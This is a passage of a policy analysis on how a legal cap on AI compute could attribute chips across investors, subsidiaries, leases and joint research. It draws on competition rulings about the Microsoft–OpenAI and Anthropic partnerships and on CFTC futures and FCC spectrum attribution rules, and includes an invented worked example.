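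A stake does tilt the investor toward its partner. Suppose Microsoft has a free chip, an outside customer offers rent $r_o$ for it, and OpenAI offers rent $r$ and expects to make a profit $v$ from each hour of use. If Microsoft owns a share $s$ of OpenAI, it does better to serve OpenAI when

$$r + s v > r_o$$

If OpenAI makes a profit of $1 an hour from a chip, Microsoft's 27 percent stake is worth 27 cents an hour. If OpenAI pays $2 an hour for the chip, an outsider can still get it by offering $2.30. In ordinary times, then, the stake works like a modest discount for OpenAI.

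In an intelligence explosion, $v$ might be much larger. At $20 an hour, Microsoft's stake would be worth $5.40 an hour, and few outsiders could compete with OpenAI for the chip. But Microsoft also has its own AI lab, and it would keep everything that lab earned. Microsoft would get $7.40 an hour in rent and profit share from serving OpenAI, so it would earn more by using the chip in its own lab if that lab could make more than that, or 37 percent of what OpenAI could make. The lab might well manage that, because Microsoft has a license to use OpenAI's models. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft could carry on alone if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The October 2025 terms also freed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) without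 OpenAI. This calculation leaves out the value of a good long-term relationship, but it suggests that an investor with its own lab is least reliable as a supplier when compute is most valuable.

The published contract terms don't give the developer much priority either. Exclusivity stopped OpenAI from buying elsewhere but didn't oblige Microsoft to supply everything OpenAI wanted. The right of first refusal gave Microsoft the first chance to sell, but gave OpenAI no priority for Microsoft's capacity. The 2023 agreement did require Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers that OpenAI had to buy time on, but that is reserved capacity, which would count toward OpenAI anyway. The CMA redacted many of the terms before publication, so the contracts may contain priority clauses that outsiders haven't seen.

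The CMA found that Microsoft's control of OpenAI's compute gave it a way to exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI, which may have affected OpenAI's willingness to act independently. In October 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

Big customers evidently came first when chips were short. One cloud company complained in an internal document that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs at steep discounts, and in 2023 another such document described turning away startups that needed GPUs for short bursts. But a customer can get priority by signing a long contract, whether or not the provider owns any of its shares.

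If a partnership ends, the investor keeps the chips. The FTC staff quote a cloud company as reasoning that if its partner couldn't raise more money, the cloud company could rent the machines to others or use them itself. For attribution, this makes the partner's cluster more a reserve for the investor than for the developer. If a developer collapsed, several hundred thousand chips could return to an investor already near its cap, which would then need room for them or new customers.

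Whether a developer could use extra chips at once depends on whose they are, because software written for one maker's chips often needs rewriting for another's. Amazon's and Google's custom chips have mostly been available only through their own clouds. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving in December 2020. Anthropic already runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so it could probably use more of either investor's chips within days. The assumption that a developer could use an investor's chips at once is therefore more accurate for Anthropic than it was for OpenAI in 2019.

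### Developers that went elsewhere

OpenAI sought other suppliers as soon as its contract with Microsoft allowed, which suggests that investors do not reliably meet their partners' demand for compute. It turned to Oracle through the Stargate project, then signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. By then Microsoft had lost both exclusivity and the right of first refusal, and OpenAI had a wide choice of suppliers.

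Anthropic's search for compute in 2026 is a better test because the company was growing so fast, with annualized revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. In April it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google. These deals fit the argument for counting investors' clusters, but Epoch AI notes that the capacity will arrive over several years. Amazon was aiming for one gigawatt of Trainium chips within 2026. Anthropic also added CoreWeave as a supplier, and in May it rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, a direct competitor with no known stake in Anthropic. A regulator that counted investors' clusters would have added all of Google's chips to Anthropic's total and none of SpaceX's, although it was SpaceX that had a finished data center to offer.

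Chip makers' investments in AI developers haven't secured them as customers. Nvidia has invested in several developers, but JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of leading developers' future computing agreements has fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent over 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit.

Even if every other step held, it wouldn't follow that the investor's chips should count now. Under a cap that counts rented capacity by the hour, the chips join the developer's total as soon as the investor hands them over, so a developer at its limit couldn't legally accept them. Counting them earlier would help only if both companies were willing to break the law and thought they could gain enough before anyone stopped them. Any provider with spare chips poses the same risk, and the remedy is frequent reporting and the power to cut off a delivery. Adding millions of chips to the total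 of every developer that has taken money from a cloud company would not help.

A narrower rule would cover the real risk. If an investor has promised a developer first call on its free chips, the law could count the free chips up to the amount promised:

$$\min(q,\ f)$$

Here $q$ is the number of chips promised and $f$ is the number the investor could release without breaking other contracts. Take a cloud company with 1 million chips, of which 50,000 are idle and 100,000 are rented on interruptible terms. A developer with first call on up to 200,000 chips would count 150,000, and a developer with first call on 80,000 would count 80,000. A developer with no such promise would count none. The rule is the same whether or not the cloud company owns shares in the developer. An unwritten promise would escape the count, but the parties would have to rely on trust because neither could enforce it.

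### How competition authorities have judged these partnerships

Whether a developer's compute counts toward an investor's total depends on how much influence the investor has over the developer. UK merger law recognizes three levels of control. A company with a *controlling interest* has outright voting control of another. With *de facto control*, it can determine the other company's policy without a majority of the votes. With *material influence*, it can affect that policy without determining it. "Policy" means how the company behaves in the marketplace, including its strategy. Moving from a lower level to a higher one can count as a merger, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can then investigate the effect on competition.

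The CMA began its review of Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and the board changed. The CMA concluded that he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and employees had also forced the board to act. It said Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them.

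Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the question was whether that influence had become de facto control. The CMA weighed three sources of power. As the largest investor, Microsoft had considerable informal influence, but it had no right to appoint a director and had given up its non-voting observer's seat on the board in July 2024. Supplying compute gave it a high degree of influence, although the January 2025 changes had reduced OpenAI's dependence. Its rights over OpenAI's intellectual property gave it some say over which other companies OpenAI worked with. Against this, OpenAI had found new investors, bought compute elsewhere and made deals that didn't suit Microsoft.

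In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Because control had not changed, the CMA had no jurisdiction over the partnership as it then stood, and too much time had passed for it to review the influence Microsoft acquired in 2019. OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft for compute, which makes a later finding of control less likely on that ground.

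Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it much weaker formal rights. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) covers Amazon's first $4 billion investment, made through notes convertible into non-voting shares. Amazon got the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and became its main but not only cloud provider for some work. The CMA said compute supply and consultation rights could in principle add up to material influence. It didn't decide whether they had, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together didn't supply a quarter of any UK market.

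Google's similar arrangement with Anthropic combined non-voting shares, convertible debt, cloud computing, distribution of Anthropic's models and advisory input on important decisions. This time the CMA did rule on influence, in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (November 2024). TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* reports that the authority found no material influence from Google's shareholding, its supply of compute or its other ties.

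The CMA also reviewed two other Microsoft deals. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, it found that Microsoft's agreements with the French developer Mistral AI were too small to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's core team, together with access to Inflection's intellectual property, as acquiring a business, but cleared the deal because Inflection had little presence in Britain. Under a cap, the Inflection case is the most worrying of the five, because a developer could take over a research program by hiring the people who run it, and a test based on shares would not detect this.

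The FTC report has less legal weight than the CMA decisions. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using company documents up to September 2024, and states that it is not a formal legal or economic analysis. It warns that a cloud company with a stake in one developer could limit the compute it offers to others. It also found that some agreements gave the cloud partner a say in the developer's business, though these rights varied in extent and in how far companies had used them. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, agreed with the report only in part.

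### Why a merger test suits a compute cap badly

Merger regulators look for a change in control. The CMA found that Microsoft had a lot of influence over OpenAI but could not act, because Microsoft had acquired that influence years earlier. A compute cap would have to account for current influence, regardless of when it was acquired. The financial thresholds used in merger review don't suit a cap either. The CMA made no finding on Amazon's influence over Anthropic, partly because Anthropic sold little in Britain, yet by the end of 2025 Anthropic was using more than a million H100-equivalents of compute.

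The process is also too slow for a developer ordering chips, who needs an answer before they arrive. The CMA's review of OpenAI took almost 15 months, partly because there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and because the companies kept changing their terms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 to 400,000 H100e during 2024.

The more basic mismatch is that merger law concerns a company's behavior in the marketplace. Microsoft's influence over whether OpenAI could work with a rival software company is little evidence of who decides what OpenAI's chips compute. The CMA recorded that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. So even the closest of these partnerships gives little reason to count the developer's chips toward the investor's total. A merger test also couldn't justify counting the investor's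 cluster toward the developer's total, because the developer would have to influence the investor, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI directs Microsoft.

An influence test would also merge too many companies. Microsoft has influence over OpenAI, Amazon is investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has invested in Anthropic. If the law treated each of these ties as material influence and counted linked companies' compute together, the five would form one group holding perhaps half of the world's AI chips. The group would immediately exceed any cap, although its members compete with each other and couldn't pool their chips. A test of de facto control avoids this because normally only one company at a time can determine another's policy. It is also close to the control test that works best for subsidiaries.

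Tests based on ownership or control don't measure the research that an investor and a developer share. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. FTC staff found that some partnerships let companies place engineers in each other's teams, and that one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Suppose a cap allows each company 1 million H100e. OpenAI could use its full allowance to find better training methods and pass them to Microsoft, which could use its own 1 million to build on them. Each company would comply, but together they would be running something close to a 2 million H100e program. A rule on joint action could cover this by giving companies one total for any project on which they exchange unpublished research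 results, for as long as the exchange lasts.

Microsoft and OpenAI have already agreed on a limit of this kind between themselves. Under their October 2025 terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, the resulting models were subject to compute thresholds, set well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time. The two companies, which know their partnership best, tied this limit to the use of OpenAI's research rather than to Microsoft's shares in OpenAI. Neither company has published the thresholds, and the April 2026 announcement doesn't mention them.

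## How limits on futures positions and radio spectrum add up related holders

Two American regulators have long had to add up what related companies hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how much one trader can bet on the price of goods such as wheat and natural gas. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) looks at how much radio spectrum a phone company holds before letting it acquire more. Both agencies use ownership thresholds well below the 50 percent used in US export controls, and both have rules for companies that cooperate without owning each other.

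### When futures accounts count together

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Speculators trade these contracts to profit from price changes, and a speculator with a large enough position can move the price. Federal law therefore limits the net position that one person may hold. Section 150.4 of the CFTC's regulations, as published on eCFR, requires a person to add an account's positions to its own if it:

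- owns 10 percent or more of the account,
- controls trading in the account, directly or indirectly, or
- acts with the account's holder under "an expressed or implied agreement or understanding".

A 10 percent owner must count all of the positions, not a tenth of them. The agreement clause applies to stakes as well as trades, so two investors who each own 6 percent and act together count as one owner with 12 percent. Anyone who controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must also add those accounts together.

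If the same threshold had applied to compute at the end of 2025, Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent would have added all of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e to Microsoft's total. A fund with 8 percent of Google and 8 percent of Meta would have had none of either company's compute added to its total.

The CFTC considered relying on control alone but kept ownership as a separate test. *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), which sets out the current rule, gives two reasons. Without the ownership test, the CFTC would have to investigate who controlled the trading at every firm, and an owner could use its stake to influence trades without being caught. Commenters asked for an ownership threshold of 25 or 50 percent, but the CFTC said none had shown that a higher threshold would work better than the one it had used since 1979.

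Past enforcement doesn't settle whether a 10 percent stake is enough by itself to require adding two companies' positions together. CME Group, which owns several futures exchanges, argued that the CFTC's orders against Vitol in 2010 and Citigroup in 2012 showed that the agency added positions together only when one company controlled the trading of both. The CFTC replied that its enforcement history was consistent with using either ownership or control as the test.

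### The exemption for independent companies

Until 2016, the exemptions for owners were narrow. They covered, for example, passive investors in pooled funds and some accounts with independent outside managers. In 2013 the CFTC proposed to let anyone who owned 10 to 50 percent of a company stop counting its positions by filing a notice. Majority owners would have needed permission case by case, and could have received it only for companies they didn't consolidate in their financial statements.

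Companies objected that a parent doesn't always control trading at a company it fully owns. MidAmerican Energy Holdings said some parents don't run the daily business of their wholly owned companies. The CFTC agreed, reasoning that a parent distorts prices by controlling trades, not by owning shares. It also worried that a strict rule would force corporate groups to monitor and coordinate trading among subsidiaries that had been independent. The final exemption covers stakes of up to 100 percent.

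If the law gives two labs with the same parent one compute total, the parent also needs to know what each lab is doing so it can divide the allowance between them. The CFTC suggested a method that requires little information: a holding company gives each of three subsidiaries 30 percent of the limit and keeps 10 percent as a cushion. Under a cap of 500,000 H100e, each lab would get 150,000, and the parent would only need to know if a lab exceeded its share.

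An owner that wants the exemption must meet five conditions. The table gives each one with a possible equivalent for AI developers.

| Condition for futures traders | Equivalent for AI developers | Evidence an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company knows the other's trading decisions | Neither knows the other's research plans or unpublished results | Messages, shared documents, meeting records |
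| Each has its own separately developed trading system | Each has its own training code and model weights | Code histories, comparisons of weight files |
| Written procedures and security, including separate locations, keep trade data apart | Separate offices, accounts and clusters | Access logs |
| No shared employees who control trading | No shared researchers or research managers | Payroll, project records |
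| No risk management system that shows one company's trades to the other's traders | No job scheduler or safety team that passes on what it sees | System permissions |

The owner files a notice that describes its circumstances, and a senior officer certifies that the conditions hold. The exemption takes effect immediately, but the CFTC can later ask for proof and cancel it. Three public policy groups opposed the exemption. Better Markets said it amounted to presuming that owners don't control the companies they own, and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy warned that traders could get around the limits by creating more subsidiaries. Another commenter quoted former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, who thought it naive to expect barriers inside a firm to withstand the pressure for profit.

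The CFTC answered that its staff would watch the filings for warning signs, such as many new subsidiaries at one company, superficially complete notices, and apparently coordinated trading after a notice. But staff have had almost no filings to watch. According to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025), staff have repeatedly promised not to pursue firms that file a notice only when the CFTC or an exchange asks for one, and the latest promise lasts until a new rule takes effect. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that firms don't submit the reports and calls its own estimates of the paperwork "hypothetical".

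This is less of a problem in futures markets than it would be under a compute cap. Brokers report large traders' positions to the CFTC, so its staff can still look for affiliates that trade in parallel. A compute regulator that relied on unfiled certificates would have no comparable record of what two labs were researching.

### Could two labs prove that they are independent?

An auditor could verify parts of the compute version. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, and copying them between companies would normally leave a trace in network logs. Copied code is also fairly easy to recognize. But a research program's most valuable product may be a finding such as "this change to the training data halves the compute you need", which one manager can tell another in conversation without leaving a record.

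The CFTC's lenient reading of its own conditions would make this worse. When it proposed the exemption, it said locked doors would usually separate two companies enough. It also said they could buy the same off-the-shelf trading software and share lawyers, risk managers and research staff who had no say in trading decisions. Allowing the same off-the-shelf software makes sense for AI too, since nearly every developer uses the same public tools. But letting companies share research staff would undermine the cap, which exists to slow research.

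AI agents need their own rule. If two labs run copies of one automated researcher with a shared memory, each lab learns what the other has tried, even if their employees never talk to each other. The auditor would have to treat a shared memory like a shared employee.

Coordination between supposedly separate companies is also harder to undo for compute than for futures. If a futures trader and its subsidiary turn out to be coordinating, the CFTC can make them reduce their positions. But if one parent owned five exempt labs, each with 500,000 H100e, the labs could work separately for a year and then quickly pool what they had learned. The regulator could take away their chips afterwards but could not remove the shared knowledge. Exempting wholly owned companies is therefore much riskier under a compute cap than under a limit on wheat futures.

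A developer with 49 percent of five companies could claim independence from all of them, which would reopen the gap that proportional counting closes. The October 2025 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, so Microsoft wouldn't have qualified as independent of OpenAI even with a minority stake.

The five conditions are most useful for a lab that a developer has spun off. The law could presume for a few years that the two companies are still affiliates, unless they first meet the conditions and pass an audit. Under the 2013 proposal, if an owner's certificate about the size and purpose of a subsidiary's positions became untrue, the owner would have had to count those positions for three full calendar months. The CFTC dropped this useful provision along with the rest of the procedure for majority owners. If a spun-off lab shared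 research with the developer, the law could similarly count their compute together, probably for longer than three months.

### Who holds a phone company's spectrum

Phone companies need licenses to transmit on particular radio frequencies. The FCC once set a fixed cap on how much spectrum a company could hold. Its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* gives the cap as 45 megahertz of certain mobile spectrum in an area, or 55 in rural areas. The cap ended in 2003. The FCC now sets limits for particular auctions and applies an initial screen to spectrum sales between companies to find deals that need closer review. It judges those deals one at a time and gives extra weight to concentration in frequencies below 1 gigahertz, which carry farther (FCC 2014).

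Section 20.22 of the Federal Communications Commission's regulations, *Rules governing mobile spectrum holdings* in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the attribution rule for both purposes. It counts any controlling interest, meaning a majority of the voting shares, any general partnership interest, or actual working control "in whatever manner exercised", including negative control, which is the power to block decisions. Other stakes count if they are 10 percent or more, and smaller ones count if they give control in practice. Officers and directors also count as holders of their company's spectrum.

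Under a compute cap, including negative control would mean that each parent of a 50-50 joint venture counts all of the venture's chips, since each parent can block the other. The phrase "in whatever manner exercised" would cover a nonprofit that owns 26 percent of a developer and appoints its board. The rule on directors fits less well. If one person sat on the boards of two developers, the rule would attribute both developers' compute to that person, who has no AI program, and would not attribute either developer's compute to the other. To combine their totals, the rule would have to link the companies themselves, and then a single shared director could cause two rivals to be counted as one holder.

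The FCC's treatment of ownership chains is better than either of the methods used in export controls and European money-laundering law. It multiplies the stakes along the chain, but treats any link above 50 percent, or any link with actual control, as 100 percent. In its example, A owns 20 percent of B. If B owns 40 percent of C, A's interest in C is 8 percent and doesn't count. If B owns 51 percent of C, A's interest is

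$$20\% \times 100\% = 20\%$$

and it does count. For the chain of three 51 percent stakes that plain multiplication reduces to 13 percent, the result would be 100 percent. A cap that combined full and proportional counting could use this calculation.

Under the FCC's rules, options and convertible debt don't count until the holder exercises or converts them, unless the agency finds that they already give control. The CFTC also disregards options to buy shares. Under a compute cap, this approach would exclude AMD's warrant to OpenAI and, before conversion, Amazon's original notes in Anthropic. The cap would need the FCC's exception too, because a developer could pay for a lab, leave its shares with a friend, and keep an option to buy them all for a dollar. The regulator should treat that lab as the developer's from the start.

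Under the FCC's rules, anyone who manages a phone company's operations under contract has an attributable interest if they can determine or "significantly influence" the company's services, terms or prices. A similar test applies to joint marketing deals. Tests like these would cover hired operators, so a developer that ran Northlake's cluster under a management contract would count the cluster's chips without owning a share. The wording would have to change, because the FCC looks at services and prices to protect competition, while attribution under a compute cap should depend on who can choose the jobs, set their priority or see their results. If the law kept the FCC's wording, a distributor with some say over how a developer sells its models might have to count all of that developer's research chips.

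The nearest court decision, *BellSouth v. FCC*, concerned which spectrum counted toward the old cap rather than who was treated as holding it. According to the FCC (1999), the court found it reasonable to count all of one type of mobile spectrum, even frequencies that companies used for data services. The decision gives limited support to a compute cap that counts Meta's advertising chips along with those that train its models, since the court was reviewing a different agency under a different law.

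### Long leases and short leases

A phone company can also rent spectrum. The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* describes two kinds of lease. In a "spectrum manager" lease, the license holder keeps control of the spectrum in practice. In a "de facto transfer" lease, the tenant takes control for a set period, but the license holder keeps the license. If either kind of lease is long-term and allows commercial use, the FCC counts the spectrum toward the holdings of both the license holder and the tenant. If the tenant sublets, the spectrum also counts toward the subtenant's holdings, so one block can count toward three companies' totals. The attribution rule doesn't list short-term leases.

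Applied to compute, this rule would count Colossus 1 toward both SpaceX and Anthropic, because Anthropic's contract runs for about three years. Double counting does little harm in the FCC's system, where a phone company over the screen gets a closer review and can explain that it has leased the spectrum to someone else. Under a hard cap, a company over the limit would have no such chance to explain, because it would already have broken the law.

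Leaving out short leases makes sense for spectrum, because a phone company can't easily build a network on frequencies it is about to lose. It has to install equipment, and its customers need phones that work on those frequencies. AI research, however, can move to another cluster in days. If a compute cap ignored rentals shorter than a year, a developer that already owned the 500,000 H100e it was allowed could rent another 500,000 for eleven months. It would have twice its legal capacity for nearly a year, which is longer than some versions of an intelligence explosion would take. Counting consecutive rentals as one would stop the developer from renewing the same contract forever, but it could still use the extra compute for the first eleven months.

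The FCC classifies spectrum leases by who has control and by length. Control would be the better test for a compute cap, because the closest lease type for a cloud contract doesn't depend on how long the contract runs. A reserved cluster resembles a de facto transfer lease, since the customer decides what the chips do. A hosted model is closer to a spectrum manager lease, since the provider still controls the machines.

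### Several developers, one research program

Suppose three unrelated developers each have 400,000 H100e under a cap of 500,000. They agree to divide a list of experiments and exchange results every night. Each uses its own chips and breaks no ownership rule, but their joint research program has 1.2 million H100e.

Under a futures rule that Congress enacted in 1968, if two or more people act under an express or implied understanding, their positions count as one person's. The CFTC says the rule applies to strangers as well as affiliates, and that the independence exemption doesn't override it.

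If the developers signed a contract, the regulator needs only to find it. Without one, it would have to infer the agreement from how they behave. The best evidence might be experiments that *don't* overlap. Rivals working separately waste a lot of compute on testing the same ideas. If there are 900 plausible changes to a training method and two developers each choose 300 at random, they should have about

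$$\frac{300 \times 300}{900} = 100$$

in common. Real researchers don't choose at random, and they tend to favor the same promising ideas, so the overlap should be larger. If three developers' logs show three separate sets of 300, and all three then adopt the best results from the whole list, coincidence is a poor explanation.

Cloud providers can't see these logs, so the regulator would need a reason to demand them. Staff working inside another developer's team, regular file transfers between clusters, and payments for research would each be a reason. Two developers adopting the same unpublished method within days of each other would be weaker evidence, because employees change jobs and bring ideas with them. Similar experiments alone would prove very little. The CFTC worried that firms sharing a trading system might know they were all using the same settings and so coordinate indirectly.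 By the same reasoning, two labs that bought the same AI research agent shouldn't count together unless the agent, or its vendor, passed one lab's findings to the other.

Published research should never count as evidence of joint action, since anyone can use it. Safety warnings need protection too, because lawyers would advise against telling a competitor about a dangerous flaw if that could lead to the two companies' compute being counted together. The rule could exempt reports of specific hazards if the company sent the regulator a copy.

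The law must then decide how much compute to combine. Futures law would treat all three developers as one person, even if they had assigned only a few thousand chips to the joint work. A more proportionate rule would be

$$T_i = o_i + J$$

where $o_i$ is the number of chips that developer $i$ uses for its own work and $J$ is the number all the partners use for the joint project. Each partner counts the whole project because it gets all the results. If the three developers each contribute 1,000 chips to a joint safety test, each has a total of 399,000 + 3,000 = 402,000 and remains legal. If each contributes 100,000, the total is 300,000 + 300,000 = 600,000, and all three are over the cap. Chips outside the project could still build on its results, so if the partners shared unpublished findings across their whole research programs, the futures approach of one total for everything would be the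 right one.

A government could run a program of this kind through its contractors. Suppose a defense ministry gives related tasks to five companies with 450,000 H100e each, collects the results, and uses them to set the next tasks. The companies may never speak to each other. Each has an express agreement with the ministry, but they could deny having any understanding among themselves. The control test fits better, because the ministry decides what the chips do and should count all the chips working on its program. This requires the cap to apply to government bodies as well as companies. If the ministry also passes each contractor's findings to the other four, the formula for joint projects should apply to the contractors too.

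Rules based on physical connections would miss most of this. The remote access rule's linked data centers and the networked clusters in Scher and colleagues' treaty depend on machines exchanging data or sharing work, but here the ministry's staff could carry the results in a weekly report. The contracts might also be secret. A domestic regulator could lack the clearance to read them or the political independence to act on them, and foreign inspectors would have even less access. The inspectors could count the chips at each site and ask who was paying for the work, but they would probably need a whistleblower to learn that five contractors were running one program.

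## One developer counted under five rules

Whether a cap limits a developer at all can depend on which of its ties the law counts. The case in this section is invented, including every company and number. The cap is 500,000 H100e. A developer, D, owns 50,000. It rents another 600,000 on long contracts from a cloud company, A, which owns 3 million and also holds 27 percent of D's shares. D uses 200,000 more in a leased data center, where the chips belong to a vehicle that investors set up to buy them. D also owns 60 percent of a subsidiary with 40,000 chips and 45 percent of a joint venture with 100,000. The subsidiary and the venture do their own AI work on their own chips, so D itself decides how 850,000 H100e are used.

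The table shows D's compute under five rules. US export controls use the majority threshold, and the limits on futures and spectrum use the 10 percent threshold. The last rule adds the rest of A's fleet, on the theory that an investor will lend its chips to the developer it backs.

| D's compute | Title | Title + majority-owned | Use + majority-owned | Use + stakes of 10% or more | The same + investor's chips |
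|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's own chips | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Rented from A | 0 | 0 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Leased site | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 60% subsidiary | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 45% venture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Rest of A's chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,400,000 |
| **Total** | **50,000** | **90,000** | **890,000** | **990,000** | **3,390,000** |
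| Within the cap? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

D complies only if the law counts chips by title. Under that rule, it could buy another 450,000 chips, use 1.3 million in all, and still comply. It could also rent any number of additional chips.

Loose drafting could produce the same result. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a "hardware cap" as a restriction on the hardware that actors may "own and use". D has 50,000 chips if that means chips it both owns and uses, but 850,000, before counting affiliates, if it means chips it either owns or uses. The paper studies how a cap would affect research and did not need to settle this, but a statute would.

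### The 600,000 chips in two totals

A law might count cloud companies by title, because their purchase records are easy to check, and count developers by use. A's total would then be 3 million, and D's, with its subsidiary, would be 890,000. These totals add up to 3.89 million, but the companies have only 3.29 million chips between them, because both totals include the 600,000 that D rents.

This doesn't affect whether D complies. But if the same cap applied to cloud companies, A would be at six times its limit, no matter how few of its chips it used itself.

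Double counting also matters when a government adds up the totals. Suppose A and D's group hold all the AI chips in a country with a treaty quota of 3.5 million. The country is within its quota, but its own figures show a violation. The error can work in D's favor too. If the law limited each developer to 25 percent of the country's compute instead of a fixed number, D's true share would be

$$\frac{890{,}000}{3{,}290{,}000} \approx 27\%$$

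and D would be over the limit. With the double-counted total in the denominator, its share falls to about 23 percent and it complies. Counting each rented chip once, toward the customer, avoids all of this.

### What lawful restructuring does to the count

D has three obvious ways to lower its count. D and its subsidiary can sell their chips to an investor and rent them back. D can reduce its stakes in other companies until they fall below the threshold, and A can do the same with its stake in D. D can also replace the 600,000 chips it rents from A with chips rented from many unrelated providers.

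| Rule | Before | Sell chips and lease them back | Cut stakes below the threshold | Spread rentals over other providers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Title + majority-owned | 90,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Use + majority-owned | 890,000 | 890,000 | 850,000 | 890,000 | 850,000 |
| Use + stakes of 10% or more | 990,000 | 990,000 | 850,000 | 990,000 | 850,000 |
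| The same + investor's chips | 3,390,000 | 3,390,000 | 850,000 | 3,990,000 | 850,000 |

The three use rules give the same total, the compute that D itself directs. To get under the cap, D would have to stop using 350,000 chips, and selling shares or hardware would not change that.

Under the investor rule, spreading the rentals perversely raises D's total by 600,000 chips, although D uses as many chips as before. The total includes all of A's 3 million chips, because A is still an investor, plus the 600,000 rented from other providers.

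The table assumes that the law counts every rental, however small. If it ignored rentals below 10,000 H100e, D could rent 9,000 from each of 67 providers, and its total under the rule for use and majority-owned companies would fall from 890,000 to 290,000. D might find that many providers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, though most of them probably hold few AI chips. If the law counted small rentals too, D would break it by leaving these rentals out of its report, and pooling the providers' reports could reveal them.

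Restructuring removes 2.54 million chips from the developer's count under the investor rule, 140,000 under the 10 percent rule, 90,000 and 50,000 under the two title rules, and 40,000 under the rule for use and majority-owned companies. As a share of the starting total, the drop is 100 percent under both title rules, 75 percent under the investor rule, 14 percent under the 10 percent rule, and about 4 percent under the rule for use and majority-owned companies.

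The share is the better measure, but it still makes the rule for majority-owned companies look better than it is, because the venture's 100,000 chips are never in the count under that rule and so can't be removed from it. The share also ignores what D has to give up. Under a majority test, D can get the subsidiary out of its count by selling 11 percent of the shares and keeping 49 percent. It sells a claim on 4,400 chips and removes 40,000 from its total, about nine for each one sold. Under the 10 percent rule, D would have to cut both stakes to, say, 9 percent. It would sell claims on 56,400 chips to remove 140,000, or about two and a half for each one sold. D would then have little say in either company, so it would really have given up control of most of the chips that left its count.

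The loss under the investor rule is harmless, because D never had the use of A's other 2.4 million chips. The two title rules therefore leave by far the most usable compute uncounted, followed by the rule for use and majority-owned companies. The two rules with a 10 percent threshold leave the least uncounted. A control test would close most of the gap between the majority rule and the 10 percent rules, because a 49 percent owner that still picks the subsidiary's board would have to keep counting the subsidiary's chips.

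### What each rule costs

A title rule is the easiest to administer. The regulator needs to know who bought each chip and can learn most of this from manufacturers' invoices. Without the invoices, outsiders can trace only a little over three-quarters of the world's AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute another 1.12 million chips to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners.

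The title rule can also put companies that don't develop AI over the cap. A exceeds it because of the chips it rents out, and the financing vehicle would too if it bought chips for three sites like D's.

Adding majority-owned companies to the count requires finding out who owns whom. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, which applies a 50 percent test to foreign companies, suggests how burdensome such a test can be across a whole economy. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) advises electronics makers to map who owns their joint ventures and downstream partners, particularly in China and Southeast Asia, where companies often own parts of each other. Parker Poe (2026) also lists universities, retailers and farm exporters among those affected. Farm exporters, which had little experience with export controls, would have to screen buyers' owners even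 when selling ordinary commodities.

A compute cap would spare nearly all of them, because only companies with very many chips could affect anyone's total. D would have only its subsidiary to report. Its providers would have to check who owned their large customers, and Avellar and Grunewald rate this enhanced check as established, not invasive and of medium effectiveness. They also note that it screens customers before a sale and doesn't monitor them afterward. If a customer's ownership changed a month after signing, someone would have to check again.

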